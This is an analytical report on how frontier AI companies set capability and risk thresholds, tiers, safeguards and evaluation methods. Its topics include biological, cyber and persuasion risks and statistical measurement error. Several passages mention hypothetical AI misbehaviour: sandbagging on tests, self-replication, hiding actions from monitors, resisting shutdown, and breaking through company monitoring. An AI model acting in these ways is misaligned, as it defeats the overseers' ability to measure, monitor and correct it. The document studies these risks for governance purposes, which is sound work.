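The frameworks combine both designs. A company first decides, by category, which capabilities need levels, and then sets the levels. Google DeepMind uses four domains: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and a joint domain for AI that accelerates AI research or escapes human control. OpenAI's voluntary framework has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has a High threshold, for models that make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a Critical threshold, for models that could open up new routes.

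OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** It can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** A plausible threat model ends in harm on the scale of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could achieve the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of actor using the tools of 2021.
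5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

Four of these describe the danger, but measurability describes the state of testing, and a danger doesn't get smaller because nobody can test for it. There is still a practical reason to include measurability, because a threshold that nobody can measure would give OpenAI's staff nothing to act on. In the three-model example, such a threshold would have a p close to 1.

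OpenAI handles this problem with a second list, the Research Categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. There are five: acting over long periods without human direction, deliberately underperforming on tests (sandbagging), replicating and surviving independently, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. Nuclear weapons could cause severe harm, but OpenAI says nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. The company promises to develop threat models and better tests for every Research Category, and to share summaries where feasible.

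Some Research Categories affect decisions even though they have no thresholds of their own. If a model might be sandbagging, OpenAI can assume the highest score it could plausibly have achieved. If a model reaches High or Critical in a Tracked Category and can also act on its own for long periods, OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself.

Choosing which domains to track is also a kind of labelling, and it can go wrong in the same ways. With a threshold, a company catches a model that improves faster than expected in a domain it tracks, but not in one it left out. Leaving a domain out is safe only if the harm from it would stay tolerable, without special safeguards, at every capability level models could reach before the next review.

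### Two opposite decisions on persuasion

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. Until then it had assessed models before release for their ability to manipulate people, for example to swing an election or spread propaganda. It decided to rely instead on its rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's reasons were that many of the risks need society-wide solutions and that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria for severe harm. It did not make persuasion a Research Category either.

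*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports mixed reactions to OpenAI's change in how the framework treats persuasion. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that makes tools against manipulated content, called the change a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, an AI ethics researcher, said it ignored context, because persuasion may be gravely dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. An unnamed safety researcher at another organisation defended the change, arguing that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and has more good uses than help with a weapon does. The article also mentions evidence of one good use, research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

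Google DeepMind took the opposite approach five months later, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably result. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the company had developed new evaluations for this, including some with human participants. The 2026 version of the framework still treats the level as exploratory and recommends only moderately costly security for it, because the harm would develop fairly slowly and society could defend itself.

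OpenAI has since brought the subject back in a limited form. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, but it sets no tiers for manipulation, while the other three risks have three tiers each. OpenAI still thinks monitoring after release deals with these risks better than testing before release.

### What the 2026 experiments found

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how persuasive AI has become. In the first of its four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points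 further than a neutral chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from speed and volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and message length, it no longer had a lead over the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then.

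Experimental results weaken the argument that nobody can measure persuasion before release. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven leading models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, so the tests can distinguish levels of persuasiveness. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour, so the effects are not limited to survey answers.

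But OpenAI's criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and a large effect in one conversation may not predict that potential well. In the first experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants gave their second rating after finishing. A campaign to swing an election would have to shift opinions for long enough to affect the vote. It might also work covertly, with a chatbot slipping in arguments whenever a topic came up, and a test based on single conversations could misjudge how effective that would be. Outside an experiment, people also have to encounter the message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats encountering a message and accepting it as separate steps, and compares the cost of chatbots with that of ordinary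 campaigning.

Persuasion meets some of OpenAI's other criteria better than others. It has a plausible path to harm, such as a campaign that talks people out of a vaccine during an epidemic. The capability also looks net new, since nobody in 2021 could hold conversations this persuasive with millions of people at low cost. The harm may not be severe enough, because a stolen election would be a disaster for a democracy but might not cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The last criterion is the hardest to meet, because opinions usually change slowly and can change back. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that persuasion fails its criteria, but that conclusion depends heavily on measuring harm in casualties and dollars.

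The sign test also partly supports OpenAI's approach. The skill that raised money for Save the Children could raise money for a fraudster, so whether persuasion helps or harms depends at least as much on the user's purpose as on the model's level. That favours rules about uses, such as the ban on political campaigning. These rules work less well against people who break them quietly, and are nearly useless once a model's weights are public.

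Giving persuasion no regular place in testing before release is harder to defend after these experiments. A Research Category would have committed OpenAI to improving the tests without tying releases to a number that nobody trusts yet. Google DeepMind's exploratory level does roughly this, and it gives the company a reason to keep measuring. Its weakness is its vague wording. The AI in the debaters' experiment moved opinion about 13 points further than a neutral chat and did better than humans on all ten issues, which looks systematic. But the definition leaves open whether 13 points is "substantial" and whether such a shift could lead to severe harm. If Google DeepMind decides that a model has reached the level, the experiments suggest limiting the length and speed of replies in political conversations as one safeguard to try.

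### Which design to use

Assessors should estimate whether a capability does more harm than good at each level, from today's up to that of the best system anyone could plausibly build before the next review. If the answer stays the same by a comfortable margin, a fixed label is the better choice because it takes less work than a threshold and doesn't depend on tests. If the answer depends mainly on who is using the capability and why, assessors should label its uses instead.

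Levels suit a capability whose net effect could change from helpful to harmful, or whose harm could become severe while it is still net helpful, provided that tests can detect the dangerous level and safeguards can remove most of the harm. If either the tests or the safeguards fall short, a temporary restriction with a set review date is the better choice. In the three-model example, that means giving up Model C until the tests or the safeguards improve.

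For a general-purpose model, it makes sense to use both labels and levels. Sorting its capabilities by category before setting levels lets testers concentrate on the few that might cause serious harm. Dangers that nobody can measure well yet belong on a separate list, with someone responsible for improving the tests.

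## Defining the thresholds, their number and their safeguards

A developer that sets levels for a capability must describe each one clearly enough that people who see the same test results will usually agree on whether a model has reached it. The developer must also decide how many levels to set and what it will do at each.

### Writing a threshold

Google DeepMind's method starts with a harm and works back to the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause it. Suppose a developer worries that a small criminal group could use a model to black out a region. The group would have to enter the grid operator's office network, move from there to the computers that control the equipment, shut the equipment down, and keep the engineers from restarting it. The group can get into the office network by itself, because other criminals sell stolen passwords, but it can't do the other three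 steps. The smallest set is therefore the capabilities needed for those three.

The set should include every skill the group needs from the model and no others. If the developer adds an unnecessary skill, such as writing convincing emails, a model without it will stay below the threshold even though the group could use that model to cause a blackout. If the developer leaves out a necessary skill, the threshold will catch models that could never cause one. The developer can check for unnecessary skills by removing one at a time and asking whether the attack would still work. Different attackers can also need different sets. A group that has bribed an engineer needs less help from the model, so a threshold written for a group without one would miss a model that is good enough for the group with the engineer.

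The developer therefore has to specify which actor it has in mind, because an undergraduate might learn a great deal from a model that would add nothing to what a state weapons laboratory already knows. The choice of actor also affects which safeguards are worthwhile. Google DeepMind does not recommend its strictest security for models that reach its weapons threshold, partly because the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it from a well-guarded company.

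Uplift compares how people do with the model and without it, so it needs a baseline. OpenAI uses unlimited access to tools available in 2021 as the baseline for its biological threshold, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline prevents small steps from adding up unnoticed. Suppose 5% of amateurs can carry out a dangerous procedure without AI, and four successive models raise this to 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%. If the threshold is an uplift of 15 percentage points over no AI, the model that reaches 20% triggers it. If testers instead compare each model with the one before, each of the four adds only 5 points and none triggers the threshold.

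Google DeepMind considers other companies' models when it judges whether its safeguards are good enough. If a rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker protections, a single new release may add little risk. But Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that if companies also counted the models they expect from competitors, each could behave recklessly partly because it assumed the others would.

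Finally, the developer has to state what it must do when a model reaches the threshold. Without that requirement, the threshold only describes how capable a model is. OpenAI, for example, must have safeguards in place before it releases a model at its High level, and while it is still developing a model at its Critical level.

### What a threshold can measure

Thresholds can be based on the computing that goes into a model, what the model can do, an event it has caused, or the risk it creates.

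| Measure | Example | When the developer knows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Before training | Better training methods, later fine-tuning, added tools |
| Capability | The model can help a novice make a known biological weapon | After testing | How many people would try, and how good society's defences are |
| Outcome | AI progress has doubled its usual pace | After it has happened | Harm that hasn't happened yet |
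| Risk | The model adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a given attack | After estimating what attackers and defenders will do | Little in principle, but the estimates are unreliable |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to test it, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Koessler and colleagues approve of using training compute as a first filter to find models that need closer scrutiny, but they would not use it to decide whether a model can be released, because it is a poor measure of capability and an even poorer measure of risk.

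In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under the proposal, a developer would have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and that OpenAI favours perplexity as the measure of general capability. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5.

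A single number like this would be convenient for an agreement between companies, if they all calculated it the same way on the same text. But it doesn't show whether a model can help someone make a virus, and a developer can make a model much more useful to an attacker by giving it tools, without changing how well it predicts text. OpenAI has not proposed where to set the first threshold, but it thinks the threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which perplexity doesn't measure directly.

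Developers use outcome thresholds mainly for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement has a capability test, met by a research agent that outperforms human scientists. It also has an alternative outcome test, met when producing a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (about four weeks) and that pace lasts for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have produced about three generations by the time the outcome test was met.

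Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar test, which a doubling of the pace of progress can meet. In its example, computing and training methods each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The test also requires that the automation of research plausibly caused much of the increase, since a company could speed up by hiring people or buying chips.

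Outcomes are harder to dispute than test scores, but they come late. The delay may be acceptable for faster research, which is dangerous mainly because of what it leads to, but a biological threshold that could be met only after an attack would be useless.

A model can also become more dangerous without becoming more capable. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage with catastrophic long-term effects, and it depends partly on how heavily people rely on these systems and how much access they have to sensitive assets. A company could quickly cross this threshold by giving an existing model new permissions, and capability tests would not detect the change.

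Capability thresholds are the most common kind in current frameworks, largely because testing what a model can do is easier than estimating what people will do with it. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), a memo based on a meeting of experts at Oxford, lists several weaknesses of these thresholds. Models have uneven abilities, so tests of one skill can miss danger in another. Test results are also lower bounds, since someone else may get more out of a model than its testers did. And the results don't show how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed.

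### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

Many industries set limits on risk itself. US aviation rules cap the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public, per plant per year, is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues propose that AI companies also start by deciding how much risk is acceptable, then trace the paths from capabilities to harm and find the level of capability at which risk would exceed the limit.

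Here is an example for a biological weapon, using invented numbers. A developer decides that its model may add no more than 0.001 a year to the expected number of attacks that each kill at least 1,000 people. It estimates that 20 groups a year will try to make a suitable pathogen, and that a group that succeeds has a 1% chance of going on to carry out such an attack. If the model raises each group's chance of making the pathogen by an amount u, the expected number of extra attacks a year is

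20 × u × 0.01 = 0.2u.

This stays within the limit as long as u is no more than 0.005, so the developer should set its capability threshold at an uplift of half a percentage point. Safeguards raise the amount of uplift the developer can accept. If they prevent 90% of the groups from getting any help, only two groups a year benefit from the model, and the highest acceptable u rises tenfold to 0.05.

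| Share of groups the safeguards stop | Highest acceptable uplift |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 percentage points |
| 90% | 5 percentage points |
| 99% | 50 percentage points |

The table also gives the developer four tiers. Below half a point, the model needs no special safeguards. From half a point to 5 points, it needs safeguards that stop 90% of groups, and from 5 to 50 points, it needs safeguards that stop 99%. Above 50 points, safeguards that stop 99% would not be enough.

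The estimate of 20 groups is the weak part of this calculation, since nobody knows how many groups will try. If the true number is 2, the model needs no safeguards until its uplift reaches 5 points. If it is 200, the threshold falls to 0.05 points, which no realistic experiment with human volunteers could detect.

Koessler and colleagues still see good reasons to set risk thresholds. Expected deaths or dollars can be compared across domains, so a company can avoid guarding heavily against a small cyber risk while neglecting a large biological one. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder to declare an estimate acceptable after seeing it. And risk thresholds account for likelihood, whereas they found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a model could possibly cause large-scale harm. Ignoring likelihood can make thresholds too strict, for example if few attackers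 have access to the model or society has strengthened its defences.

Koessler and colleagues also acknowledge that risk is hard to estimate. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies know their models while governments know more about the attackers. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low estimate, and there is enough uncertainty to make one look plausible. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate separate steps, such as acquiring, producing and releasing a pathogen, so that nobody estimates the final result alone. But better estimates would not settle how much risk to accept. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, they cite limits that differ 100,000-fold across industries and countries, from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year.

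The level of a threshold should also depend on how many scenarios it covers. The US once had separate risk limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast from a rocket launch. It replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, which is close to their sum. AI companies that set separate thresholds for biology, cyber and loss of control would likewise have to divide the total acceptable risk among them.

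For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. A company would set its capability thresholds using risk estimates, expert judgement and established principles of safe design, then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding what to release. It could also compare a risk estimate directly with the risk threshold before a release. Exceeding the risk threshold might require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests, without automatically blocking the release.

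They would even let a company keep a capability threshold that appears to allow too much risk, if the capability has substantial benefits or there is good reason to distrust the risk estimate. This is sensible when estimates are as uncertain as the one above, but it makes it easy for a company to dismiss any result it dislikes. Publishing the estimate and the reasons for setting it aside would at least let outsiders object.

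### Tiers with numbers

Caputo and colleagues want to define the tiers with numbers wherever possible. Each tier would cover a range of combinations of likelihood and severity. In their illustration, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the minor harm and a 5% chance of the serious one might not be. The public could then see how much risk it was being asked to accept, and a regulator could add up the risks from different companies, a total that no company would see by looking only at its own models. For example, if ten companies each create an independent 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, the combined yearly chance is about 1%.

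They consider cybersecurity a promising place to start. Defenders already report many attacks, which gives a baseline. AI will probably cause minor damage to weak systems before it causes major damage to strong ones, so estimates can improve along the way. Loss of control is much harder to estimate because possible outcomes vary widely.

Where the error bars are too wide, the memo recommends tiers based on scenarios. The top tier would mean that a chosen harmful scenario had fully happened, and lower tiers would mean that parts of it had. For loss of control, a lower tier might begin when a model hides one of its actions from a monitor, and the top tier when it copies itself to outside computers and resists attempts to shut it down. Where scenarios don't work either, the memo recommends tiers based on capabilities, which are mostly what companies use now.

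One way to tell whether the error bars are too wide is to check whether they span several tiers. In the pathogen example, a model that raises a group's chance of success by one percentage point needs no safeguards if 2 groups a year try, safeguards that stop 90% if 20 try, and safeguards that stop 99% if 200 try. A developer that can't tell whether to expect 2, 20 or 200 groups can't use the tiers to select safeguards, but it can still learn from the calculation that better information about attackers would be worth getting.

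### What the current thresholds say

The biological thresholds of the three companies have similar aims but differ in their details.

| Company | Who gets the help | Compared with | What the help makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (High) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools of 2021 | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| Anthropic (non-novel weapons) | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated | Making or obtaining, and using, weapons that could be catastrophic |
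| Google DeepMind (uplift level 1) | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |

A model that helps novices make a pathogen but doesn't help them release it could reach OpenAI's threshold and stay below Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's threshold is partly a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, which depends on likelihood as well as severity.

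Anthropic's threshold applies to AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and use them. The policy gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background, but it doesn't define a measure of "significantly". The AI Security Institute's experiment on planning a virus procedure, in which models multiplied the odds of success by 4.7, shows why a measure is hard to choose. If 1% of people would succeed unaided, that increase in odds raises the success rate to about 4.5%. If 40% would succeed unaided, it raises the rate to about 76%. The relative improvement in odds is the same in both cases, but the success rate rises by about ten times as many percentage points in the second, so whether the help is equally significant depends on which measure is used.

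The threshold also requires weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", so applying it involves judging both probability and scale. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is more specific. It concerns a well-resourced team that would otherwise need one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The company suggests comparing with the best AI of 2023, and describes the harm as comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

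A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with tools and without human intervention, it can find flaws unknown to the software's makers and build working exploits for them, whatever their severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can plan and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

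If testers give a model 20 well-defended systems and it breaks into 6, whether 6 counts as "many" depends on how they chose the 20 and whether the threshold refers to a number or a share. "Hardened" could mean that a system has the latest patches, or that a skilled team has spent months trying to break it. Testers also have to decide what counts as human intervention. Most assessors would probably ignore a person restarting the model after a crash, but they might count a suggestion about which part of the program to examine. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, it described the threshold more plainly as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This wording clarifies what counts as human intervention but doesn't define "many".

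*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, finds the Critical cyber threshold extremely high and the High threshold vague. A model can reach High by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws. The review objects to the emphasis on automation, because AI could make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work. The threshold therefore misidentifies the smallest set of dangerous capabilities, since a skilled gang doesn't need a model to do everything. Google DeepMind avoids this mistake by referring to uplift with high-impact attacks, but its threshold is just as vague, because the uplift only has to be "sufficient" to add expected harm at severe scale.

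OpenAI could remove some of this vagueness with numbers, for example by defining "many" as 10 out of 30 named systems. But the owners would patch those systems, a developer might train its model on similar ones, and after a year the list would be a less accurate measure of the world's defences. It would be better for OpenAI to keep the general wording in the threshold and, before each round of testing, publish the result it will treat as reaching that threshold. The company could then update the test without changing what the threshold means.

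Anthropic's table of thresholds has no entry for cyber attacks, but the company still restricted access to Mythos Preview. This shows that a developer can act without a threshold, but outsiders then have no stated level to check its next decision against.

### Attaching safeguards to a tier

Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to connect safeguards to tiers. A risk budget lets the developer choose any combination of safeguards that reduces the risk to an acceptable level. Prescribed safeguards are specific measures that a regulator requires for every model in a tier, whatever they cost.

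A risk budget gives developers a reason to find cheaper and better safeguards, but applying it requires knowing how the safeguards work together. Suppose a model creates a 0.4% yearly chance of some disaster and the limit is 0.1%. A filter on the model's answers would stop 60% of attackers, and identity checks would stop 50%. If the two work independently, 40% of attackers get past the filter and half of those pass the checks, which leaves 20% of the original risk, or 0.08%. But if everyone who can beat the filter can also fake an identity, the checks add nothing and the risk is 0.16%, which is above the limit. Prescribing specific safeguards avoids this calculation but may require measures that are outdated or unnecessary. Caputo and colleagues think measures against the theft of model weights may be worth prescribing regardless of cost.

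Google DeepMind handles security and release differently. For security, it recommends a level on a scale developed by RAND for each Critical Capability Level. It recommends slightly more than level 2 for weapons, cyber and manipulation, level 3 for AI that has substantially accelerated AI research, and level 4 for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on AI capabilities, at similar cost. This is because a thief with enough computing power could use that AI to reach much more dangerous capabilities quickly. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and the company can decide that a lower level is adequate, for example if comparable models elsewhere have no better protection.

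Google DeepMind requires its staff to develop safeguards, test them, and estimate the remaining risk before releasing a model. If the model reaches a Critical level, they must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough in the setting where people will use it. A governance body then decides whether to approve the release. This process applies to misuse risks only when people outside the company will use the model, but for AI that could accelerate research or escape control, it also covers high-risk uses inside the company.

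OpenAI's requirements vary by category. At the High level, all three categories require strong security for the model. Biology and cyber also require safeguards against misuse before release. Cyber further requires protection against misbehaviour by the model itself when OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale, since a model that can hack might break through the company's monitoring. At the Critical level, the 2025 framework lists no safeguards and requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate ones.

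A placeholder like this is easy to write years in advance, but it leaves the hardest work until the dangerous model is nearly finished. OpenAI was still developing its stronger controls when it found that Astra might be Critical. In its August 2026 account, OpenAI promised to revise the framework to cover safeguards for both training and release.

Anthropic used to define AI Safety Levels with specific lists of controls. It still uses the term for its current protections, but found lists too rigid for future models. Its policy instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make. For known biological weapons, the developer should be able to make a strong argument that using or stealing the model will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The policy suggests measures this argument would probably need, including restrictions that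 are hard to get around and precautions against opportunistic theft.

This lets a developer adopt a better safeguard without waiting for someone to amend a list. It also makes compliance harder to check, because an auditor can confirm that a company has installed a particular filter, but competent auditors may disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different standards, and would ideally have independent bodies judge the arguments.

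The policy also separates what Anthropic recommends for the industry from what it promises to do alone. For novel biological weapons, it recommends protection that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, roughly RAND's level 4. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses of the model, and to help policymakers detect and respond to such threats. It is therefore not committed to the safeguards it considers necessary for the industry, even if one of its models crosses this threshold. Anthropic argues that if it paused while less careful competitors continued, the world might end up less safe.

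### How many tiers

OpenAI (2023) called its first Preparedness Framework a living document. The framework graded risks as low, medium, high or critical. The company could release models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, so the boundary between low and medium had little effect on releases. In April 2025, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) announced a sharper focus on the most important risks, and the new version kept only the high and critical levels.

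OpenAI reintroduced a lower tier in May 2026, in the separate framework it wrote for regulators. For cyber and weapons, that framework's Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow High and Critical. Tier 1 covers models that offer little more than public sources do or give minor help to experts. It also covers some material help to attackers who use known methods. The document discusses safety measures for all tiers together and doesn't assign any specifically to Tier 1. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so Tier 1 seems to serve mainly as a description for regulators.

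Google DeepMind added two Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026, one for weapons and one for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that the company cannot rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. A model that reaches either level needs an assessment of the remaining risk and approval before release, but not a safety case, and the framework recommends no particular security level. For the stealth level, Google DeepMind also promises periodic assessments of the risk that the model will act against its developers' intentions, including during internal use. This level is unusual because it applies when the company cannot rule out the harm, even if it has not shown that the model could cause it.

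Anthropic has moved away from general levels. It once committed to defining the tests for each new safety level by the time it had a model at the level below, but dropped this commitment in March 2025 because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be close to helping novices make weapons and still be far from automating research, and putting both thresholds in one level would suggest that they need safeguards at the same time. Anthropic now sets out safeguards for each threshold separately. It has also considered adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards. Anthropic therefore objects to grouping different capabilities together, but not necessarily to having several tiers for a single capability.

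The law leaves most of these choices to the companies. California's SB 53 allows developers to use several tiers of thresholds but doesn't require them to. The EU's Code of Practice does require tiers based on capability, and lets developers add estimates of risk to them. It also requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, which could soon matter for OpenAI. A model that meets the Critical cyber threshold almost certainly belongs in Tier 3, the highest in the May framework, so the company would need to define a fourth tier for Astra. That would be useful, because OpenAI would have to consider what an even more dangerous model could do, and how to contain it, before building one.

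An extra tier of safeguards mainly helps with models of intermediate capability. Suppose full safeguards use 20% of a model's computing, and a developer applies them only when the model scores at least 60 out of 100 on a test of dangerous skill. A model that scores 55 gets no safeguards. If the developer adds a tier at 40 with safeguards that use 5%, models that score between 40 and 60 get some protection, and moving up to full safeguards takes another 15% instead of 20%. The developer also has time to try out its monitoring on a less dangerous model.

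But a second threshold also gives testers another boundary to measure and argue about. If their results can be wrong by 5 points either way, and models are spread evenly across the scale, 10% of models fall close enough to a single threshold to be doubtful, compared with 20% for two thresholds. Less is at stake in each dispute, though. With one threshold, 10% of models are in doubt over a cost of 20, which averages 2 per model across all models. With two, 10% are in doubt over a cost of 5 and another 10% over a cost of 15, which also averages 2. The second threshold therefore doubles the number of cases in which somebody has to run more tests and reach a decision, without increasing the total cost at stake in those cases.

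Other industries often use two thresholds, which create three tiers of risk. Risk above the higher threshold is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two thresholds, companies must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Below the lower threshold, no special measures are needed. The middle tier encourages steady improvement, but critics say its standard is vague and can hold back innovation.

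It is most practical to set a boundary where the right safeguards change. In the pathogen example, the boundary is at an uplift of 5 points because safeguards that stop 90% of groups are no longer enough there. If a developer would treat models on both sides of a boundary the same way, it can record the difference in its test results and avoid arguing over which tier a model belongs to. By this standard, Google DeepMind's Tracked levels are worth having, while OpenAI's Tier 1 is of little use to anyone but a regulator unless it gets its own safeguards.

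## Measuring a capability close to a threshold

Developers judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold mostly from its test scores. A score records how one version of the model did on one set of tasks, with the tools, instructions and computing that the testers gave it. The capability is what the model could do for a competent user on the tasks relevant to the harm. The difference between score and capability is unimportant when a model is far from the threshold, since a model that fails apprentice-level hacking tasks clearly can't cut off a region's power. But when a model is close to the threshold, a few points can determine whether developers add safeguards.

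*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies two terms from social science, reliability and validity, to this problem. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives consistent results, and valid if it reflects what the testers want to measure. Random error makes a measurement less reliable, but it varies from test to test and averages out over enough tasks. Averaging doesn't remove systematic error, which makes a measurement less valid by pushing every result the same way.

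### Random error on a hundred tasks

Suppose a developer decides that a pass rate of 60% on a type of hacking task marks the threshold, and gives each model 100 independent tasks drawn from a much larger pool. The true rate, p, is the share a model would pass if it attempted the whole pool. The standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the score and the true rate, is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

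where n is the number of tasks. With p = 0.6 and n = 100, this is about 4.9 percentage points. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so the 95% interval is about plus or minus 10 points. A score of 55% is therefore compatible with true rates from about 45% to 65%.

A model with a true rate of 62% has crossed the 60% threshold but would score below it about three times in ten. A model with a true rate of 58% would score 60% or more nearly four times in ten.

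| Number of tasks | 95% interval | Chance that a model with a true rate of 62% scores below 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10 points | 30% |
| 400 | ±5 points | 19% |
| 1,600 | ±2.4 points | 5% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many tasks, which is cheap for multiple-choice questions but very expensive when each task is a simulated network that takes an engineer weeks to build.

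These figures assume that the tasks are independent, which is seldom true of real tests. Five tasks that involve the same kind of web server partly repeat one another, because a model that can handle that server will tend to pass all five. If the tasks come in families of m, and results within a family have a correlation of r, the square of the standard error is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 families of five tasks and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 3. The standard error rises from 4.9 to 8.5 points, the interval widens to about plus or minus 17, and the 100 tasks are only as informative as 33 independent ones.

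METR (2026) allows for this in its estimates. It recalculates each result many times from randomly redrawn data, drawing first task families, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task. The spread of the recalculated results gives the uncertainty interval.

Giving a model more attempts at the same tasks can do little to reduce the uncertainty in its score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed the mixed third half the time, the standard error on 100 such tasks would be 5 points with one attempt each and about 4.2 with six. No number of attempts would bring it below 4.1, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happened to be in the test.

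### Errors that push one way

A developer could run 10,000 independent tasks and get a score of 57%, with an interval of plus or minus 1 point. If its testers had used the model badly and lowered its score by 8 points, the true rate would be 65%. Because the test was so large, the developer would be very confident that the model was below a threshold it had already crossed.

This kind of error usually comes from poor elicitation, meaning that testers haven't done enough to bring out the best a model can do. The model may need better tools, clearer instructions or more computing time than they gave it. Before its main test, METR tries different set-ups on a small separate group of tasks and fixes spurious failures. Afterwards it checks whether the model ran out of its computing allowance. Refusals also lower scores. If a model refuses 20 of 100 tasks and passes 50 of the other 80, its score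 is 50%, but its pass rate on the tasks it attempted is 62.5%. An attacker who gets round the refusals would probably see a pass rate closer to the second figure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the leading AI companies, recommends distinguishing refusals from inability.

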